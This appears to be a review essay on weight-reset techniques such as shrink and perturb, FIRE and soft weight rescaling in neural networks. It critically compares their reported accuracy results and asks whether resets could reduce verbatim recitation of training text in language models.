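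The score measures importance to the current data, which is not the same as generality. After training, most images produce almost no gradient, so the few that the network fits badly have the most influence on the score. For example, the gradient at the logits is 30 times as large for an image whose correct class has a probability of 0.7 as for one at 0.99. The method may therefore protect some of the weights that the hardest images depend on.

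The weights selected for reset were concentrated in the upper part of the network. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the sets of weights kept after successive portions overlapped heavily in the early layers and less in the last block. The method also reset some early weights, which later-layer forgetting never does.

In the main experiments, data arrived in eight portions for the CIFAR sets and three for Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. After each portion arrived, the network trained for 50 epochs on all the data so far. The table gives the final test accuracy of a ResNet-18.

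| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 89.5 | 63.0 | 81.4 |
| Training from scratch | 92.2 | 64.5 | 82.9 |
| RIFLE | 90.1 | 61.4 | 82.1 |
| Shrink and perturb | 91.8 | 64.5 | 80.8 |
| Later-layer forgetting | 91.4 | 67.0 | 82.1 |
| Learn, Unlearn and Relearn | 93.3 | 69.6 | 85.5 |

Using the data to choose which weights to reset gave the best result on all three datasets, by 1.1 to 2.7 points over the next best method. Most scores varied by about half a point between runs. This method also did best with three other convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where shrink and perturb and later-layer forgetting mostly failed to beat a plain warm start.

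Over eight growing portions of the data, the warm-started and reset networks each took as many steps as 225 epochs on the full data, while the final network trained from scratch took only 50 epochs' worth. Retraining from scratch each time data arrives takes the same total computation, so the comparison is fair for someone who must update a model eight times, but it doesn't show that resets beat a long run on all the data. With the full recipe of Zaidi and colleagues, a ResNet-18 without resets reached 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and 77.9% on CIFAR-100 in 200 epochs, well above any score in the table.

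It is also unclear whether the baseline was well regularised. In a search over learning rates and weight decays with four portions of CIFAR-10, ordinary training fell to 75% at one setting, while the reset method stayed above 94% at every setting. But in the main comparison with four portions, the reset method scored 93.7%, below its worst result in the search.

Some of the other figures are inconsistent. Ramkumar and colleagues describe the gain over a warm start on CIFAR-10 as 4.8 points, but their scores give 3.85. Two CIFAR-100 experiments, one with all the earlier data and one with a store of fewer than 200 images, have identical cumulative error counts but different final accuracies. The general ranking is probably sound, since it recurs across many settings, but small differences deserve little weight.

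Training only on the newest portion of the data is a harder test of whether the network needed the reset weights, because it can't use old images to relearn what it lost. The method still reached 89.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.9% for a warm start. However, resetting only the final layer reached 86.4%, so most of the gain did not require using the data to choose which weights to reset.

Ramkumar and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels added, and their method had the best test accuracy at every noise level, but they did not count how many wrong labels the network fitted. They did report the generalisation gap, which measures memorisation indirectly because it equals the average of Feldman's memorisation score. On CIFAR-100 the gap fell from 31.5 points with a warm start to 22.4 with their method. Later-layer forgetting memorised slightly less by this measure, with a gap of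 21.2 points, but had lower test accuracy.

### Staying close to the old weights

FIRE replaces the choice of λ with an optimisation problem. It defines two quantities for each layer, where W is the layer's old table of weights and W̃ the new one. The first is the squared distance between them, which Han and colleagues use as a measure of stability, meaning how much of the old network survives:

‖W − W̃‖² = the sum of the squared changes in all the weights

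The second, deviation from isometry, measures how unevenly a layer treats its inputs:

‖W̃ᵀW̃ − I‖²

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The deviation is zero when the columns of W̃ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so that the layer amplifies all directions equally. FIRE looks for the W̃ closest to W with zero deviation.

This problem has a known solution, W̃ = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2). Any weight matrix can be described as a set of directions, each with a strength, and the solution keeps the directions and sets every strength to 1. For example, a layer with two directions of strengths 3 and 0.5 has a deviation of (3² − 1)² + (0.5² − 1)², or about 64.6. Setting both strengths to 1 reduces the deviation to zero and moves the weights a squared distance of 2² + 0.5² = 4.25.

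Computing the exact solution is slow for large layers, so FIRE approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, known as Newton–Schulz iteration:

1. Divide W by its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to get X.
2. Replace X with 1.5X − 0.5X(XᵀX).
3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times, usually five.

Each repetition changes a strength s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, which leaves s = 1 unchanged and raises anything between 0 and 1. In the example, the overall size is 3.04, so the strengths start at 0.99 and 0.16. After five repetitions they are 1.00 and 0.88, and the ratio between them has fallen from 6 to 1.1.

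Five repetitions achieve less in a wide layer. With 512 equally strong directions, step 1 gives each a strength of 0.044, and five repetitions raise it only to 0.33. FIRE can therefore leave the weights much smaller than the exact solution would, and some of its benefit may come from this reduction in size, as with ordinary shrinking.

Han and colleagues prove that a low deviation is linked to three signs of a network that can still learn: a tighter upper limit on the curvature of the loss, more independent features, and fewer inactive units. For the last result, if the square root of the deviation, ε, is below 1, every unit's average activity lies between √((1 − ε)/(1 + ε)) and √((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) times the layer's average. With ε = 0.5, the range is 0.58 to 1.73, so no unit is close to inactive. The proofs assume idealised inputs, and ε can still be far above 1 in a wide layer after five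 repetitions.

The measurements partly agree with the theory. Of the resets compared, FIRE had the lowest deviation and stayed closest to the old weights, and it left a smoother loss surface than shrink and perturb did. DASH also smoothed the surface particularly well, but moved the weights much further.

In the ten-step experiment, FIRE lost little or no accuracy at each reset. It also avoided the drop when the new data included new classes, which Han's team tested in 20 phases on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The two convolutional networks converged more slowly with a regulariser that penalised the same deviation throughout training.

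FIRE takes under 1% of training time, so extra computation can't explain its gains. In reinforcement learning tests, Han and colleagues gave every method the same saved network and replay buffer and applied one reset halfway through. FIRE beat shrink and perturb on three Atari games. It beat a full reset on one of them and was competitive on the other two. On three simulated humanoid tasks, shrink and perturb did about as well as FIRE.

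The image experiments are less informative about regularisation because they test weight penalties as alternatives to FIRE. They do not show how much FIRE adds to a training recipe with tuned weight decay and augmentation.

FIRE also cannot separate memorised content from general knowledge. It doesn't use training examples, and it preserves every direction in the weights, whatever that direction encodes. Making the directions more equal in strength could even give a weak direction that holds one image's details more influence than before. Han and colleagues measured accuracy, curvature and distance, but not memorisation, so their results support FIRE as a way to keep training effective but provide little evidence about what it erases.

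### Shrinking without erasing

Soft weight rescaling gives up on erasing anything at the moment of the change. It acts after every gradient step and adds no random values, so it is closer to weight decay than to a reset. If a layer's weights had size n₀ at the start of training and have size n now, the method multiplies them by

c = (λn₀ + (1 − λ)n)/n

With n₀ = 10, n = 25 and λ = 0.01, the new size is 0.1 + 24.75 = 24.85, so c is 24.85 / 25 = 0.994. Shrinking the biases by the accumulated factor keeps every predicted class unchanged, so only further training can correct what the network has memorised.

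The proof that the weights stop growing is short. The rescaling removes λ(n − n₀) from a layer's size at each step, so it removes more as the layer grows. If a gradient step can add at most g, the two balance when

n = n₀ + g/λ

With n₀ = 10, g = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the layer stops growing at size 15.

Soft rescaling also restores the balance between layers. Suppose two layers both start at size 10 and grow to 40 and 20. Weight decay multiplies both by the same factor, so the first stays twice as large. Soft rescaling with λ = 0.1 reduces them to 37 and 19, a ratio of 1.95, and repeated steps bring the ratio closer to its starting value of 1.

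Oh and colleagues tested it on fixed data sets as well as growing ones, which makes it a direct alternative to the regularisers used in ordinary training. Every run lasted 200 epochs with the Adam optimiser. Half of the runs had a constant learning rate, and in the other half it fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Smaller gradient steps let the rescaling pull the weights back too far, so the runs with a falling learning rate used a variant that resets n₀ to the current size at each drop. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

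| Data and network | Constant rate: none | L2 penalty | Soft rescaling | Falling rate: none | L2 penalty | Soft rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 97.9 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 65.0 | 71.2 | 71.6 | 65.7 | 73.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100, small convolutional | 32.8 | 38.8 | 39.1 | 34.9 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| CIFAR-100, with batch normalisation | 32.3 | 42.2 | 41.3 | 34.8 | 45.3 | 44.5 |
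| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 43.5 | 41.3 | 40.8 | 51.7 |

In the small networks, soft rescaling and an L2 penalty scored within two points of each other, and the penalty was sometimes better. In VGG-16, soft rescaling beat the penalty by 4.3 points at a constant learning rate and by 10.9 points with a falling one.

Soft rescaling made a large gain on VGG-16, but it had a tuning advantage over the L2 penalty. The L2 penalty had five possible strengths, while soft rescaling had 25 combinations for networks with normalisation layers, because the classifier and the layers below it had separate settings. The settings chosen for VGG-16 use both. Oh and colleagues also selected settings by test accuracy, which favours the method with more combinations to try. A lead of nearly 11 points is too large for this to explain alone, but every method used the same initial learning rate of 0.001,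 so a better-tuned L2 baseline could still narrow the gap.

With growing data, soft rescaling beat shrink and perturb in the warm-started VGG-16. In the ten-portion experiment, shrink and perturb led early, but soft rescaling overtook it from about the middle, with no sudden drops in accuracy. When VGG-16 could train only on the newest portion, soft rescaling kept its accuracy from falling at any stage.

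These results suggest that erasure matters less to accuracy than its advocates suppose, since a method that preserves every prediction at each step can match or beat one that adds random noise. But Oh and colleagues measured only accuracy, so a network trained this way may have memorised fewer examples, or just as many with less harm.

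## Have resets been tried on language models?

Researchers have applied resets to language models to train larger models with fewer computing resources, to update a model as its data change, and to adapt a model to new languages. None of these experiments measured whether resets reduce memorisation, which takes a different form in language models. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the main worry is that it will reproduce private or copyrighted passages from its training data.

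### How to measure recitation

The usual test for memorisation gives the model the opening tokens of a training passage and checks whether it continues the passage word for word. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) uses the first 50 tokens as the prompt and counts the passage as memorised if the next 50 all match. The model always outputs its most probable next token (greedy decoding), which can understate the risk of leaks. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which randomised decoding nearly doubled that risk.

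The test does not compare the model with one that never trained on the passage, as Feldman's score does. A model can continue a list of consecutive numbers correctly without having memorised it, so Borkar and colleagues excluded passages that the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

Language models mostly recite text that appears many times in their training data, according to Xiong and colleagues, who report that removing duplicates cut recitation about tenfold. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted chosen passages into the continued training of Pythia models and also found that the models needed considerable repetition before they could recite a passage. Several of the recited web passages that Borkar and colleagues give as examples are standard cookie notices.

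It is unclear whether resets would reduce recitation much. The forget-and-relearn hypothesis predicts that after a reset, a model would relearn a cookie notice repeated across many web pages, because doing so lowers the loss on all of them. It also implies that resets are more likely to erase a passage that appears only once, which is more like a wrong label on a photograph, but models seldom recite such passages anyway.

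### Growing a small model into a larger one

*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* tests whether a trained small model is a better starting point for a larger one than random weights. The larger model has the same number of layers but is wider, meaning that it represents each token with more numbers. The method adapts shrink and perturb:

1. Multiply every weight of the small model by 0.4.
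2. Place each of its weight tables in a corner of the larger table that the wider model needs, and fill the rest with zeros.
3. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 1/√width to every entry.
4. Train the larger model as usual.

Growing a model from 32 million to 286 million parameters widens it from 256 to 1,280, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.028. The old weights fill 4% of a matrix that grows this much in both dimensions. A trained weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus noise, and a new weight is just noise.

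The new units can't learn without the noise. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, the unit outputs zero and a small change to any one weight leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradients for those weights are zero. When the model grew from 32 million to 286 million parameters, the final loss on held-out text was 2.76 without noise and 2.46 with it. The noise lowered perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) from 15.8 to 11.7.

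Shrinking helps the new units compete with the old ones. At the start, the new units carry only a weak signal from the noise. Shrinking the old weights to 40% makes that signal about 2.5 times as strong relative to the old units' signal, and shrinking them to 20% makes it five times as strong. The new units then receive larger gradients. In tests with three small models and three training lengths, the best shrink factors were usually between 0.2 and 0.4. The old weights dominate if the factor is near 1, and little of what the small model learned survives if it is near 0.

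None of the language-model runs used weight decay, so adding well-tuned weight decay might remove some of the benefit of shrinking, as it did in Zaidi and colleagues' image classifiers.

The grown model learned faster than one trained from scratch, but its advantage shrank as training continued. For each amount of compute, the study estimated the largest growth factor at which a warm start still matched training from scratch. The table gives this limit for a model with 287 million parameters. A limit of 1 means growing a smaller model gave no advantage.

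| Compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Limit if the small model already exists | Limit if its training counts as a cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| 4.01 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 7.54 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 8.72 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 9.90 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

By the end of a full training run, growing a small model helped only up to about four or five times its parameter count, and only if the compute used to train the small model was not counted. The ninefold growth from 32 million to 286 million parameters is beyond that limit, and the study used it only to compare noise levels. The limits come from curves fitted to a few growth factors and are uncertain. Refitting on resampled data gave a standard deviation of 2.2 for the limit at the largest budget.

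The study gives no single figure for the compute saved and recommends doubling the model's size as the safest choice. Its fitted formulas suggest that growing a model gives a slightly lower final loss than training from scratch. With 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common reference amount, they predict a loss of about 1.69 for a 286-million-parameter model grown from one about half its size and 1.72 for one trained from scratch. For a 77-million-parameter model, the predicted difference is close to zero. Longer training favours starting from scratch.

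An established alternative, HyperCloning, copies the small model's weights so that the larger model initially gives the same outputs. When a 77-million-parameter model grew to 287 million parameters, the loss early in training was 4.18 with HyperCloning and 3.14 with shrinking, zeros and noise. By the end the losses were 1.69 and 1.67, so the second method mainly sped up training.

At 1.2 billion parameters, the grown model also scored higher on all six multiple-choice benchmarks than a model trained from scratch. But both models scored close to chance on several of them, such as MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, where they scored 26.4% and 26.0%.

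### Keeping a protein model up to date

Protein language models are trained on proteins written as sequences of amino acids. Their training data change every year as biologists add new sequences and remove faulty or redundant ones. In *CoPeP*, Patil, Malviya and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from ten yearly releases of a protein database, from 2015 to 2024. They trained a 120-million-parameter model on each release in turn, for 100,000 steps per release, and compared six ways of moving from one release to the next. One applied shrink and perturb at the start of each year, and another simply continued training.

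The plain warm start did worst of the six methods on a validation set of 10,000 proteins that experiments have confirmed exist. Shrink and perturb improved on it by about as much as most of the other methods did. The best method was a form of replay that mixes in proteins from earlier years and favours those that have stayed in the database longest.

Shrink and perturb did best on PEER, a set of 14 tasks about the function, location and structure of proteins. Patil and colleagues compared each method's best saved model by how often it beat the others across tasks and years. A model trained from scratch on a single year's data for the same total number of steps did almost as well, so longer training may explain much of the result. Other methods did best on the two remaining benchmarks.

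Patil and colleagues suggest that shrink and perturb did well on PEER because it encourages broader generalisation, but they did not measure how many training sequences each model had memorised. Their experiments, which also used weight decay, show that the method is practical in a model of this size trained for hundreds of thousands of steps.

### Resetting the embedding layer

The embedding layer of a language model is a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, reset this table to new random values every 1,000 steps while training a 12-layer model on English. They also reset the table's optimiser state and learning-rate schedule. The other layers trained without interruption for all 125,000 steps, and so trained with about 125 different versions of the table.

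The purpose was to make the model easier to adapt to a new language, which took three steps after the English training:

1. Freeze the body and train new embeddings on unlabelled text in the new language.
2. Separately, freeze the English embeddings and train the body on an English version of the task.
3. Combine the new embeddings with the adapted body.

Chen's team used only five million tokens of text for each new language. The table shows accuracy on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing would score about 33%.

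| Language | Standard training | With embedding resets |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 65.8 | 62.8 |
| Spanish | 68.0 | 74.0 |
| Chinese | 53.2 | 63.5 |
| Arabic | 41.2 | 59.5 |
| Thai | 35.3 | 59.7 |
| Average of 14 new languages | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| English | 86.1 | 85.1 |

The resets helped in 13 of the 14 languages, and helped most in languages very different from English. They also sped up adaptation. After 5,000 steps, average accuracy was 57.8% with resets and 37.2% without. The average score rose from 34.3 to 43.4 on one question-answering test and from 36.1 to 49.0 on another.

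These gains apply when text in the new language is scarce. Chen and colleagues note that earlier work using far more text averaged about 66% on XNLI without resets, higher than the 62.7% they obtained with resets and little text.

They suggest that a standard model relies on shortcuts tied to its particular embeddings, and that resets force the body to learn more general reasoning. A simpler explanation is practice. Adapting to a new language begins with new random embeddings, and the body had already recovered from these more than a hundred times. The results fit both explanations, but the one-point loss in English fits practice slightly better, because more general reasoning should have helped there too, or at least done no harm.

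### Would resets reduce recitation?

A limited literature search found no study that compares recitation in language models trained with and without resets, although one may exist under other terms. Huang and colleagues found that recitation draws on the model's general language abilities and does not depend on a separate set of weights. Methods designed to remove specific passages often failed and also made the model worse. A reset strong enough to stop recitation would therefore probably damage general ability too, which the model would then have to relearn.

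They also found that later, presumably better, versions of a model memorise new passages more readily. A reset that improves a model's ability to learn could therefore make it recite more of its training text.

The closest measured intervention is pruning, which permanently sets some weights to zero. Resets of the smallest weights in image networks also start by setting those weights to zero. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) removed the smallest weights from trained Pythia models and tested whether the models could still reproduce 5,000 training passages. The table gives their results for the largest model (12 billion parameters), averaged over pruning levels of 35% and 45%.

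| Where the smallest weights were removed | Passages recited (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.2 | 7.42 |
| All layers | 1.4 | 8.20 |
| Attention layers only | 0.8 | 10.79 |
| First quarter of the layers | 1.2 | 8.79 |
| Last quarter of the layers | 1.0 | 8.33 |

Every kind of pruning reduced recitation and made the model worse at predicting text. Pruning the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, reduced recitation the most but raised perplexity by 45%. Removing weights from the first or the last layers had similar effects, which fits the evidence that language models do not store memorised text in one place.

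The exact numbers are doubtful, because a table in the detailed results gives two recitation rates for the same unpruned 410-million-parameter model, about 1.5% of passages in one half and 0.5% in the other. Gupta and colleagues also did not train the models further after pruning, so their results suggest what might happen to recitation immediately after a reset, but not whether it would return once training resumed on the same text.

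### Remedies during and before fine-tuning

In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs. Recitation rose sharply in the first few epochs, often before the models reached their best performance on held-out data, so ordinary early stopping came too late to prevent it.

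As a warning sign, they measured the share of four-, five- and six-token sequences in the model's continuation that also appear in the true one. Passages that the model later recited had usually scored higher an epoch earlier. They stopped training when the average score passed 20%. As an alternative, they added a penalty to the loss whenever the model became much more confident about such a sequence than the original model had been. They also tested the goldfish loss, an existing method that leaves some tokens out of the loss. The table averages their main results over six models.

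| Method | Passages recited (%) | Loss of task performance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18.4 | – |
| Stopping at the warning score | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Penalty on short sequences | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Goldfish loss | 6.1 | 5.2 |

The penalty cut recitation by about 70% compared with no remedy. Slack and Al Moubayed report a reduction of about 40% relative to stopping at the warning score, but their averages give 34%. The penalty also adds computation because the original model has to run alongside the one in training.

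Removing risky passages before training reduced performance less. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a model once, recorded which passages it memorised, and trained a classifier to predict them from measurements on the original model. One of the most useful measurements was how much the loss on a passage fell after a single gradient step on that passage alone. They ranked one million fine-tuning passages with the classifier, removed the 10% most likely to be memorised, and trained on the rest.

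On computer code, this cut the share of passages that a 1.5-billion-parameter model recited from 3.71% to 1.86%, averaged over three runs. Removing a random 10% of the data reduced it only to 3.65%, so having less data does not explain the effect. Recitation fell from 0.86% to 0.01% on mathematical web pages and from 4.87% to 2.90% on chatbot conversations. Across five kinds of text, perplexity on held-out passages rose by at most 1.6%, and accuracy on general benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 points.

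The small drop in performance fits the finding that the text language models recite is often repeated boilerplate. A language model loses little by training on fewer copies of a licence or a cookie notice, whereas an image classifier does worse without rare photographs.

The recitation rates in the two fine-tuning studies are not comparable. Slack and Al Moubayed trained for up to eight epochs, prompted with 12 to 20 tokens and checked the next 20. Borkar and colleagues checked 50 tokens after one epoch.

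Fine-tuning would also be the natural place to test resets, because it repeats a small data set, as the image experiments do. During pre-training, a model sees much of its text only about once, so it may never relearn what a reset erased. A direct test could use Slack and Al Moubayed's set-up, reset the upper layers or apply shrink and perturb between epochs, and compare the result with two equally long runs, one without resets and one with their penalty. It would need to count recited passages right after each reset and again at the end of training. These models memorise within a few epochs, so recitation could drop at every reset and still return before training ends.
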